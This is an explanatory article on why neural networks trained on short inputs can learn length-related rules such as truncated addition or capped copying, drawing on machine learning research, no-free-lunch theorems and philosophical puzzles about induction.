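# Length-agnostic and length-related rules: why training on short inputs leaves the learned algorithm ambiguous

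## Two rules that agree on every short input

Length generalization is a machine learning system's ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in its training data. For example, a system trained to add numbers of up to three digits length-generalizes if it also adds ten-digit numbers correctly. Many systems fail at this because short examples fit more than one rule equally well. The intended rule works at any length, while other rules match it on short inputs but give different answers on long ones.

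Most research on the problem concerns transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers in a set of examples, the training set, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The network's rule is whatever the final weights compute, and because nobody wrote it, researchers have to work out afterwards what it is.

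### Truncated addition

Suppose someone trains a network on sums of two numbers with up to three digits each. Rule A is ordinary addition, column by column with carrying:

f(a, b) = a + b

Rule B drops every digit above the third from both numbers and adds what is left. Here "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1000:

f(a, b) = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

| Sum | Rule A (ordinary addition) | Rule B (truncated addition) |
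|---|---|---|
| 712 + 455 | 1167 | 1167 |
| 5712 + 1455 | 7167 | 1167 |

Truncated addition cuts only the inputs, so it can still produce a four-digit answer. It agrees with ordinary addition on all one million pairs of numbers below 1000. Once either number reaches 1000, the two rules always disagree, and truncated addition gives an answer that is too low by a multiple of 1000 (6000 in the example above).

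Trained networks have learned this rule, contrived as it looks. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained a small transformer on 10,000 sums of numbers below 1000. It scored almost 100% on unseen sums of the same size, but 0% on longer ones throughout training. For 1,349 + 2,705 it returned 1,054, which is the answer to 349 + 705. The researchers checked every pair of numbers below 10,000, and the outputs all matched truncated addition. A network they trained on multiplication also dropped the thousands digits, returning 32,768 (128 × 256) for 3,128 × 4,256.

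The result is not specific to three digits. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives the general formula (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ) for networks that label digits by their absolute place, since the places above the n-th contain only zeros in training. Experiments with four-digit and five-digit training sums supported the formula.

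Large commercial models make different errors. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the GPT-5 generation, since superseded, on adding random pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or from carrying incorrectly where a column added up to 9 or 10, rather than from dropping digits. The carrying errors looked largely random and independent, as they would if a model followed a correct procedure unreliably, so they are weak evidence of a wrong rule. The alignment errors give more reason to suspect one. Column addition works the same way for any number of digits, but GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units called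 tokens, groups digits in threes.

### Copying that stops at ten

The second example concerns the length of the output. A network learns to copy strings of up to ten symbols. It writes one token at a time and stops by emitting a special end-of-sequence token, so it also has to learn when to stop. At every step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) reduces the stopping decision to a single number, the end-of-sequence token's margin. The network keeps writing while the margin is zero or negative and stops once it becomes positive.

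Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the correct rule in *Copying Under Repetition*. When the network has copied k symbols of an n-symbol source string, the next token is symbol k + 1 if k is less than n, and the end-of-sequence token if k equals n. A capped version of this rule would stop when k reaches n or 10, whichever comes first. On a string of seven symbols, full copying and capped copying both stop after the seventh. On a string of fourteen, full copying reaches the end, while capped copying stops after ten correct symbols.

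*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) reports behavior very like capped copying in small transformers trained on strings of the letters a and b. In one version, the training strings were 31 to 40 letters long. Errors began as soon as strings exceeded 40 letters, mainly because the network stopped too early. Its output up to that point was mostly correct.

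Results are less tidy for larger models. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) took models already trained on general text and trained them further to copy random strings of at most 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings and then dropped sharply, but the length at which it dropped differed for each model, so the training maximum alone does not determine that length.

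Leading models of 2026 still sometimes stop copying at the wrong point, for a reason that has little to do with training lengths. Guo and colleagues found that models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which copy random text almost perfectly, may write too much or too little when the text is a long run of one letter. A model can usually keep its place by matching the last few symbols it wrote against the source, but in a run of identical letters every place looks the same.

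### The general form

Write f for the intended rule, |x| for the length of an input x, and L for the greatest length in the training data. Truncated addition and capped copying are both instances of a rule h of this form:

h(x) = f(x) if |x| ≤ L

h(x) = anything at all if |x| > L

A *consistent rule* is any rule h that gives the right output on every training example. The *training length range* is the set of lengths that occur in training, usually everything up to L. The definition doesn't constrain h beyond this range, so h may truncate, stop early, return zero, or be right on even lengths and wrong on odd ones. The intended rule is the consistent rule that is also correct beyond the range.

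A *length-agnostic rule*, such as column addition with carrying, applies the same procedure to inputs of every length. A *length-related rule* gives the intended answers within the training length range but fails outside it, because it depends on input length, output length or position in a way the task does not.

"Length" can refer to several different quantities. The rule for truncated addition depends on a digit's position in the input, while the rule for capped copying depends on the number of symbols already in the output. In a counting task from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), length means the number of output tokens. It can also mean the number of steps a problem takes. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues trained models to tell whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. They kept every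 string at 30 bits, in both training and testing, and varied only the number of ones. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect in that range but, on average, no better than guessing outside it.

The words "in a way the task does not" also matter, because some tasks can be done correctly without using every digit. To add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 100, a network needs only the last two digits of each number and can ignore the rest. With 101 in place of 100, every digit counts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained networks on both tasks with four-digit numbers. With 100, accuracy was 100% at every length they tested, up to nine digits. With 101, it was 100% up to four digits, zero at five and around 1% beyond. Both networks had learned to drop digits, but that is a length-related rule only for the second task.

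A length-related rule could also be a patchwork, with a separate method for each length, rather than one good procedure with a cut-off. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) contrasts networks that share one mechanism across lengths with networks that build a specialized solution for each. With a patchwork, training at one length does little to improve performance at the next. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) raises this possibility for addition in a Gemini Pro model. The model's errors did not fit a formula that assumes one procedure for all lengths, but did once the prompt dictated the steps. This evidence is suggestive, though it comes from error curves and not from examining the model's internals.

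### What breaks the tie

If several rules fit the examples equally well, something other than the examples has to determine which one a learner prefers. Researchers call this *inductive bias*. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) separates two choices that any learning method has to make: which rules to consider, and how to break ties among those that fit equally well. In a neural network, the architecture determines which rules the weights can express, and the training algorithm strongly influences which of them the weights end up expressing. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) traces inductive bias to the same two sources.

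Work on length focuses mostly on one part of the transformer, the *positional encoding*, which supplies information about where tokens are in the input. A transformer reads its input as a row of tokens, and each position gathers information from other positions through attention, which scores the tokens available to it for relevance and takes a weighted average of what they carry. To add two numbers, the network has to find the digits that belong to the same column, so it needs the tokens' positions as well as their identities. An absolute encoding gives each token its index (first, second, third), while a relative encoding gives the distance between two tokens, such as "four places back".

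The difference appears on inputs longer than any in training. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, describe it for learned absolute encodings, which have a separate list of adjustable numbers for each position. If no training input reaches the seventeenth position, the numbers for that position are never used, so the training examples don't adjust them. They keep their random starting values, or fade to zero under a common setting that shrinks all weights. "Four positions back", by contrast, means the same in a sequence of 16 tokens as in one of 48. But long sequences contain distances that short ones lack, so a relative encoding also leaves some distances untrained.

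### Why an ordinary test set does not show the problem

The usual check on a trained model is a test set: examples that the developers hold back from training and use only to measure accuracy. A high score shows that the model has done more than memorize. But the check carries an assumption, which Sterkenburg and colleagues set out in their account of statistical learning theory. Training examples and new examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution D. The quantity that matters is then the true risk of a rule h, the probability that it gets a random draw from D wrong:

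risk(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y), for (X, Y) drawn from D

Let D contain only correct sums of numbers below 1000. Ordinary addition and truncated addition both have a risk of exactly zero on D, so a larger test set drawn from D cannot separate them. This is consistent with the theory, whose guarantees cover only inputs that D can yield. The near-perfect test score in the three-digit experiment was accurate, but it was compatible with a score of zero on longer sums.

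*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) describes this geometrically, with short inputs occupying a low-dimensional slice of the space of all inputs. In the three-digit experiment, for example, the researchers padded the numbers with leading zeros, so the network had a slot for the thousands digit, but that slot held a zero in every training example and in every test example of the same length.

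The test score on inputs of familiar lengths does not help in choosing the model that will do best on longer ones. In 2022, Anil and colleagues compared networks that had the same architecture, the same training data and roughly the same error on familiar lengths, and differed only in training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. Their accuracy on longer inputs differed widely. Models with 244 million to 64 billion weights also failed on longer inputs in much the same way. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites a growing body of evidence that model size and the number of training examples often do not determine whether a model succeeds on longer inputs.

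### Why long inputs are missing from training

The obvious remedy is to include long inputs in the training and test sets. This is easy for addition, since a short program can generate sums of any length, but it is not easy for other tasks. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, point out that longer sequences require more computation and memory. In a standard transformer, attention compares every pair of positions, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

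Long examples are also rare. Anil and colleagues plotted the lengths of proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and of worked solutions in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. In both, most entries are short, and the number of entries falls quickly as length increases. Long problems are also far more varied than short ones, so the few long examples cover that variety poorly. Yet long inputs are the ones people want help with. Chen and colleagues list long documents, conversations with many turns, complex code and long chains of thought, which are the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

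Adding longer examples, where they exist, raises L but does not remove it, because every training set has a longest example. A network that drops every digit above the third may, after training on five-digit sums, drop every digit above the fifth instead.

Researchers propose three ways to select the intended rule. The first is to rely on the learner's preference for simple rules. Ordinary addition needs no clause about the third digit, so a learner with this preference should arrive at it. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* describes an earlier study, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, which proposed that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data in RASP, a small programming language modelled on what a transformer can compute. The second way is to build the network so that it cannot easily express a length-related rule, for instance by giving it distances but not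 absolute positions. The third is to choose training examples that length-related rules fit badly. Experiments in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* lend this some support. Networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize to other lengths at all, and raising the maximum training length increased the number of tokens beyond it that the networks could handle.

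## Why the training data cannot choose between them

Truncated addition is one of many wrong rules, and for a small enough task we can count them all. Suppose the task is to label each binary string yes or no, for example according to whether it contains an odd number of ones. The training set contains all 14 strings of one, two or three bits, each with its correct label.

### Counting the rules that fit

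There are 16 strings of four bits, and a rule can answer yes or no to each independently. That gives 2^16 = 65,536 ways to extend the training data to strings one bit longer. All of them fit the training data exactly, but only one labels all 16 strings correctly. In general, there are 2^(N+1) strings of length N + 1, so even with a label for every string up to length N, there are 2^(2^(N+1)) ways to label those longer strings.

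| Greatest training length N | Strings of length N + 1 | Ways to label them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 9 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

Longer training examples do settle the lengths they cover. Adding all sixteen four-bit strings cuts the 65,536 labellings down to one. But the five-bit strings then admit more than four billion. (If the learner considers only a suitably restricted class of rules, a result by E. Mark Gold shows that enough length does eventually settle the matter.)

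Taking a vote among the consistent rules doesn't help either, because for any four-bit string, such as 1011, 32,768 of the labellings give yes and 32,768 give no. Picking a labelling at random is no better than tossing a coin for each string. Just under 4% of the labellings get twelve or more of the sixteen strings right.

### A no-free-lunch theorem for longer inputs

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* proves a more general version, for any finite sets of inputs and outputs. Its theorem is one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to David Wolpert's work in the 1990s. Roughly, they show that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

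The theorem measures an input's size by its dimension because character count can mislead. "1 + 1234" has fewer characters than "123 + 123", but it is the larger addition problem, with four columns instead of three. The paper therefore represents a sum as a list of digit pairs, one per column starting from the units, and each pair is one dimension. The sum 712 + 455 becomes [(2, 5), (1, 5), (7, 4)], and 5712 + 1455 has the same three pairs followed by (5, 1). Training on three-column sums gives no information about how a fourth pair affects the answer, unless the learner already assumes that every column is added the same way.

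The theorem needs some notation:

- X_N is the set of all inputs with up to N dimensions, and X_M is the part of it with up to M dimensions, where M is less than N. All training inputs come from X_M.
- Y is the set of possible outputs.
- c₁ and c₂ are two rules that agree on every input in X_M.
- F is the set of all functions from X_N to Y that agree with c₁ on X_M. Since c₂ agrees with c₁ there, F is the same set for both.
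- ℓ(a, b) is the loss, the penalty for answering a when the right answer is b.
- D is any probability distribution that gives every input in X_N some chance of turning up.

The theorem then states:

Σ_{f ∈ F} E_{x∼D}[ℓ(c₁(x), f(x))] = Σ_{f ∈ F} E_{x∼D}[ℓ(c₂(x), f(x))]

One way to read this is to take c₁ and c₂ as the rules that two learners have settled on, and f as the true rule. If we add up each learner's expected loss over every f consistent with the training data, the two totals are equal. For example, ordinary addition (c₁) and truncated addition (c₂) have the same total. Ordinary addition has the lower expected loss when it is the true rule, but this advantage is cancelled by its higher loss under other possible rules.

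The proof splits the inputs into those in X_M and the rest. On X_M, every f in F gives the same answers as c₁ and c₂, so neither rule has an advantage there. On the remaining inputs, F contains every possible function. For any such input x, each output in Y is the value of f(x) for equally many functions f, so any answer a rule gives at x is correct for exactly 1/|Y| of the functions, where |Y| is the number of outputs. Sums of two numbers below 10,000 run from 0 to 19,998, so ordinary and truncated addition each give the correct answer to 5712 + 1455 for one function in 19,999. With yes/no labels, the share is one in two, as in the tied vote.

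The counting in that last step works if every wrong answer carries the same penalty, but it can fail for other losses. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) notes that the theorems for this kind of learning apply only under certain common conditions on the loss function. Suppose the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty is the square of the error. Over the three possible true answers, always answering 1 gives a total penalty of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while always answering 0 gives 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. A learner can therefore do better by choosing middling answers. This is a gap in the theorem as stated, but it doesn't help anyone find the intended rule.

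The theorem also assumes that training contains no long examples at all, and even a few can make a large difference.

A second example in the paper, about straight lines, shows how little a learner may need to assume. A slanted line divides a plane into a yes side and a no side, and all the training points lie on the horizontal axis. Their labels show where the line crosses the axis but not its slope, so lines at many different angles separate the training points equally well but classify the rest of the plane differently. A learner that knows the slope in advance needs only the crossing point, which the training data supply.

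### What the average leaves out

Trained networks may still do better than guessing on long inputs, because tasks such as addition, copying and sorting are not random draws from F. The sum in the theorem gives every function in F the same weight. Among the 65,536 ways to label the four-bit strings, "an odd number of ones" counts once, and so does each arbitrary table of yeses and noes. Most of the 65,536 are arbitrary tables that nobody sets as tasks.

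*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* makes this precise with a formula. A learner's performance depends on an inner product of two lists, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, one list describes the learner's guesses and the other describes which targets occur. The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is high when the learner puts its weight on the functions that occur. The no-free-lunch average treats all targets as equally likely, and in that case no learner can be better aligned with them than another.

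The data alone still do not justify preferring one learner to another, even when the candidates are tested on held-out examples. A scientist who picks from a set of favourite algorithms by how well each predicts held-out parts of the data is following a fixed procedure from data to prediction. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* points out that such a scientist is therefore a learning algorithm too, and the theorems apply to the whole procedure.

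*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes an absolute guarantee, that a learner works well on any task, from a weaker guarantee relative to a model, meaning a stated set of candidate rules. The no-free-lunch theorems exclude only the absolute kind, so it may still be possible to prove that a certain learner will find the intended rule if that rule treats every column alike. Short examples cannot show whether the rule meets that condition.

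People who disagree about length generalization can still accept all of this. Either the model's architecture or a preference for simpler rules would supply the assumption needed to select one rule, while better training data would leave fewer rules that fit.

### Hume's bread, Goodman's emeralds and Kripke's "quus"

David Hume made this argument in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs it with his example of bread. Someone who has only eaten nourishing bread expects the next loaf to be nourishing too. This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume asked what could support that assumption. Logic alone can't, because a loaf that looks the same could poison the eater without contradiction. Experience can't either, because any argument from experience already assumes the resemblance.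 Hume attributed such inferences to custom, a natural habit of the mind, and did not advise anyone to stop making them. Custom in this sense is close to what machine learning researchers now call inductive bias. The encyclopedia treats the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of the logical half of Hume's dilemma, since any given learner does badly in some possible situations.

Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past doesn't specify in which respects, and in 1955 Nelson Goodman turned that vagueness into a "new riddle of induction". Call an object *grue* if it is green and first observed before a certain time t, or if it is blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue. The first emerald examined after t will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue, and both predictions extend a pattern that fits every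 observation so far. "Grue" has the same form as truncated addition, with t playing the role of the training maximum L, because each matches the expected rule up to a boundary and all the observations fall within that boundary.

An everyday example in the same encyclopedia entry shows that the simpler-looking pattern is not always the one to extend to new cases. Someone may have been under 40 on every birthday so far, but that gives them no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one.

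Saul Kripke's example, from his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, is about addition itself. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition of the function, which Kripke called quaddition, or "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic objects that the person always meant quaddition by "plus", so the answer consistent with their past use is 5. Every earlier sum fits both functions. Saying "I am following the same rule as always" doesn't help, because the person only ever gave themselves, in Kripke's words, "a finite number of examples". Practising on larger numbers doesn't help either, because the sceptic can move the cut-off to just beyond the largest numbers the person can add.

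Quaddition resembles a length-related rule, but Kripke's question about it differs from Hume's and Goodman's. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke's sceptic grants the person perfect memory and full access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts *makes it the case* that they meant addition. The sceptic is therefore not asking for better evidence. Kripke rejects the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis, because simplicity might help in finding out what somebody meant but cannot create a fact about meaning where there is none. Half of this puzzle disappears for a trained network, because its weights determine an output for every input it can take. Anyone who wants to know whether it computes 125 or 5 can run it. The ambiguity that matters during training is Goodman's, about which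 rule the examples will produce. Kripke's question still applies to which rule the designer meant, since the designer also has only finitely many examples to show.

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, brought the argument into machine learning in 1980. He showed that a learner that chooses rules only by their consistency with the training examples can never classify an example it has not seen, because the consistent rules split evenly over the answer, as they do over 1011. He called any other basis for choosing between rules "bias". The word usually means a defect, but a learner needs bias in this sense to classify new examples.

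### Early statements about neural networks

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, studied networks that learn procedures such as addition and sorting. They observed that collecting enough examples to distinguish the intended program from all the others is impractical. They suspected that networks "spuriously depend" on features of the training examples that are unrelated to the program, such as the length of the inputs.

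Researchers tested this idea by teaching a network recursive procedures. After adding one column, the addition program calls itself on the remaining columns, and the network's memory resets to zero at each call, so it retains nothing about how many columns came before. After training on very few examples, the recursive networks solved every valid input. The training examples were complete step-by-step records of the procedure, not just questions with answers. The result fits the suspicion that networks learn rules tied to input length, but doesn't prove it, because such records rule out many wrong programs by themselves.

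Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, draw a box around the training data, from the smallest to the largest value of each feature, and point out that infinitely many predictors match the target everywhere inside it. They conclude that, without further constraints, a predictor that matches inside the box is "extremely unlikely" to match outside as well. The first claim is the counting argument. The second also requires training to be about as likely to produce one matching predictor as another, which is the equal weighting of the no-free-lunch average. Real training need not work that way. Dubois and colleagues themselves cite experiments from 2018 in which networks of the type they used sometimes found solutions that generalize, though rarely.

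In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, a study of transformers that learn arithmetic, Duan, Shi and Xu (2023) cite both Hume and Mitchell. They write that any finite training set has infinitely many continuations, so the practical problem is to give the model a bias toward "the rule we desire". They counted a model as successful if it kept at least 99% accuracy at ten times the training length, and models they trained on numbers of about six digits answered every tested sum of up to 60 digits correctly. This is strong evidence that the models learned addition, but a rule that departs from addition at the 61st digit would also pass the test.

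Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, divide the possible sums into a seen and an unseen domain. Under their definitions, training numbers of up to five digits give 10^10 seen pairs. Allowing a sixth digit raises the total to 10^12 pairs, 99% of them unseen. Citing earlier work by Abbe and colleagues, they describe length generalization as impossible in general unless the model gets extra information, either from symmetries of the task that its designers build in or from additional training examples constructed to show those symmetries.

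### "Spurious" depends on what the designer wanted

Cai and colleagues call a dependence on length spurious because it is irrelevant to the "true program semantics", meaning what the program should do. But those semantics are in the designer's mind, or in a specification that the network never receives, and not in the training set.

Suppose a designer trains a network to store names in a database field that holds ten characters, and every name in the training data fits. The examples are indistinguishable from those for copying whole strings. The intended rule is capped copying, so a network that reproduces a fourteen-letter name in full is wrong. Truncated addition can also be correct. An adding machine with three digit wheels for each number and one more for the final carry computes exactly that function. Computers commonly work within fixed widths too. Sabbaghi and colleagues defend padding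 every number to the same length by arguing that most computations represent numbers with a fixed number of bits.

Their own experiments contain a less obvious case. They filled the space in front of each number with padding symbols, so the training examples always had some padding between the plus sign and the second number. A model trained on numbers of up to five digits did well on much longer ones, but its accuracy fell abruptly when the numbers reached 50 digits and left no room for padding. The researchers call this a spurious correlation, and anyone who knows what addition is will agree. But the padding appeared as regularly in the training data as the plus sign, so only someone who already knows the task can tell which of the two is irrelevant.

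Kripke's argument does apply to networks here. He held that what a person means by "plus" determines how they *ought* to answer, which is different from how they will answer. Running a network on long inputs shows how it answers, but counting any of those answers as a mistake requires a standard from outside the network and its training examples.

Dependence on length is also not in itself a reason to reject a rule, because in some tasks the right answer or procedure depends on length. Bubble sort, one of the tasks in the study by Cai and colleagues, sorts a list by sweeping through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their version uses a counter to stop the program once the number of sweeps equals the length of the list. If a network trained only on lists of up to five numbers learned always to make five sweeps, it would be ignoring length and would leave some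 longer lists unsorted.

Position can matter legitimately in the same way. Dubois and colleagues give the example of translation from German, where the verb often comes at the end of the sentence after a subordinate clause, so a translation network may sensibly go straight to the last word. If every training sentence has nine words, "look at the last word" and "look at the ninth word" fit the data equally well, but only the first rule also finds the last word of a thirty-word sentence.

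## How length becomes part of a learned rule

Training examples contain no explicit maximum length, so a model that learns a rule such as capped copying must learn the cap indirectly. It can do so through absolute positions, because the encodings for positions beyond L stay untrained. Length can also enter the rule through how the model decides when to stop writing, through the range of the outputs, or through a simple statistic of the input that gives the right answers on short examples.

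### The decision to stop

If no training output has more than L tokens, the network can fit the data with this rule:

stop when the output is complete or has L tokens, whichever comes first

It relies on the position of the end-of-sequence token, which always comes within the first L + 1 tokens in training. Learning to predict that token may also be harmful because the network has to track how much it has written to predict the token confidently, and that count can interfere with the rest of its computation.

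In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) looked for both effects by training networks in pairs. One network in each pair was trained on examples with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the other on the same examples without it. Most of the networks were LSTMs, an older kind that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary, called its hidden state, from each token to the next.

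The simplest task used strings of two kinds of bracket, nested up to four, six or eight deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to track which brackets are open, but not its position in the string. A prediction counted as correct if the network put more than 80% of its probability for closing brackets on the right kind. Every network scored perfectly at the training lengths. On strings about ten times longer, the networks trained with the end token scored 0.60, 0.68 and 0.68 for depths four, six and eight, while those trained without it scored 0.86, 0.98 and 0.96.

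The networks' hidden states may explain why. When Newman and colleagues plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most, the states formed clusters that corresponded to the brackets currently open. In networks trained with the end token, these clusters were stretched into what the researchers call "length manifolds", and the hidden state drifted from one end of a cluster to the other as the string went on. Past the training length, the states piled up at the ends of the clusters or left them, and the predictions got worse. The hidden states drifted much less in networks trained without the end token.

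The training set probably encouraged the counting. It contained only long strings (88 to 116 symbols at depth four), so the end token never appeared early, even where all the brackets were closed and the string could have ended. Networks trained without the token still encoded where a long string was allowed to end, and a simple classifier could identify these points from their hidden states with 92% to 100% accuracy.

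The next task was SCAN, a synthetic dataset for translating commands into robot actions. "Walk left twice", for example, becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk. The researchers trained on outputs up to a cut-off length and tested on longer ones, up to 48 actions. They used a *length oracle* to judge what the network wrote separately from where it stopped. They blocked the end token, let the network write past the correct length, and then cut the output at the best place.

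| Exact-match accuracy on longer outputs | Cut-off 22 | Cut-off 26 | Cut-off 33 | Cut-off 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained with end token, stops by itself | 16% | 61% | 45% | 85% |
| LSTM, trained with end token, oracle stops it | 18% | 71% | 74% | 95% |
| LSTM, trained without end token, oracle stops it | 61% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| Transformer, trained with end token, stops by itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
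| Transformer, trained with end token, oracle stops it | 53% | 76% | 77% | 97% |
| Transformer, trained without end token, oracle stops it | 58% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

At a cut-off of 22, the two kinds of network failed for different reasons. The transformer mostly stopped at the wrong place. Blocking the end token raised its accuracy from 0% to 53%, and removing the token from training added only five points. Removing the token from training helped the LSTM, but blocking it hardly did. Once the end token became the LSTM's most likely output, its hidden state stayed in one region, a "length attractor", even when the token was blocked. The LSTM then repeated its last action or produced unrelated ones.

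The 22-action cut-off also excluded commands such as "walk around left thrice" from the training set, because they need 24 actions. About 80% of the test set used that pattern, so some of the errors come from its unfamiliarity and not from length alone.

Translation from German to English gave no clear result. With the oracle, removing the end token from training changed the BLEU score on longer sentences by between −0.22 and +1.32 points. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Newman and colleagues had already removed the final punctuation, but they suspect that ordinary sentences contain other, subtler cues to their length.

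These experiments date from 2020, but later work has found the same dependence in other settings. Zavoral and colleagues, whose small transformers stopped copying too early, also trained a version in which padding symbols after the copied letters brought every output to 70 tokens, so that the end-of-sequence token always came at the same position. The models still stopped copying at the maximum length seen in training and went straight to the padding, so the end-of-sequence token cannot be the only cause. Any symbol that marks the end of the content can have the same effect. String reversal failed differently, with wrong letters in the part the models did write.

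Models can revert to their training length on both shorter and longer inputs. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models to transform four-letter strings step by step, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The models failed on strings of three and five letters, and in sample outputs they added or removed letters to return to the training length. Every training string had four letters, so the rule "write four letters" fitted all the examples. Larger models (LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B) showed similar trends after further training on the same kind of data.

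The most practical example comes from chatbots. Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example replies. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights, on replies of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. When asked for articles of up to 4,000 words, the three versions wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The model's earlier training had included much longer texts, so the limit came from the fine-tuning replies. Adding 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words raised the limit past 10,000 words.

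Chatbots of that period commonly stopped at around 2,000 words, even when users asked for more. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested requests for up to 32,768 words and found that models' actual maximum output lengths often differed substantially from the claimed ones. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites the opposite fault in models that describe images. After training on long captions, they often keep writing after they have covered everything in the picture.

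### The range of outputs

A network can also fail when it doesn't have to decide when to stop. In *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to read a random string of bits and return a single number. In one task the number was the mean of the bits, and in the other it was the length of the string. Training strings had 1 to 10 bits, and test strings had up to 50.

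Without a positional encoding, the network predicted the mean almost as well on long strings as on short ones. Its predictions of string length became inaccurate beyond 10 bits under all four positional settings the researchers tried, and the error kept growing as the strings got longer.

The network predicted the mean far more accurately than it could have by always guessing 0.5, which is close to the mean of most long random strings. At 50 bits, that guess would give a mean squared error of 0.25/50 = 0.005, while the network's error was about 0.00001. The network also did well on a second dataset whose means were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

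Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of the answers. A mean lies between 0 and 1 at any length, whereas the length of an 11-bit string is already larger than any answer in training. The simplest length-related rule here is a capped count:

h(x) = min(|x|, 10)

This rule fits the training data because no training answer is above 10. The error curves show that the networks failed beyond that point, but they don't show that the networks followed exactly this rule.

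The paper also derives error bounds for a simplified transformer. For a test string of n bits and training strings of up to L bits, the expected squared error E(n) satisfies:

length task: E(n) = O((n − L)²)

mean task: E(n) = O(1)

The first expression allows the error to grow with the square of the distance from the training range, while the second puts a fixed limit on it. This is because the simplified transformer averages one contribution from each token. For the mean, each 1 contributes 1 and each 0 contributes 0, so the average is correct at any length. For the length task, the bit values are irrelevant, so every token should contribute the same amount. But the average of identical contributions doesn't depend on how many there are, so the output is some constant Γ.

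Training then sets the constant Γ to (L + 1)/2, which minimizes the average of (Γ − l)² over the lengths l from 1 to L. With L = 10, the simplified model outputs 5.5 for every string, so its squared error at 50 bits is (50 − 5.5)² = 1,980.25.

This shows how averaging discards the count, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment. A model that always answers 5.5 is wrong on every training example, since the right answers are whole numbers, so its rule isn't consistent with the training data. The researchers chose settings that let the real transformers fit the training set, so we can't tell from the theorem which rule those networks used past 10 bits.

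A follow-up experiment is more informative because it used the same strings and changed only how the answer was expressed. The network learned to output 1/√n instead of the length n, and the researchers converted its output back to a length. Its predictions were then nearly perfect up to about 35 bits. Training on √n or log n also helped, but less.

The new target, 1/√n, has closer values for long and short strings than n does. It falls from 1 to 0.316 over the training range and is 0.169 at 35 bits, so the network has to go only 0.147 beyond familiar outputs, instead of 25 with n as the target. However, converting the output back to a length magnifies errors more as n increases. An output error of 0.001 shifts the predicted length by about 0.06 at 10 bits, 0.4 at 35 and 0.7 at 50, which may partly explain why the error rises again on the longest strings.

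The experiment supports the output-range explanation but doesn't rule out others. Averaging suits the mean for the reason given above, and it may also suit 1/√n, because any single token's share of an average shrinks as the string grows. The method requires the designer to know in advance how answers change with length. Du and colleagues saw the same failure and the same kind of improvement when the target was the sum of the bits, which also grows with length.

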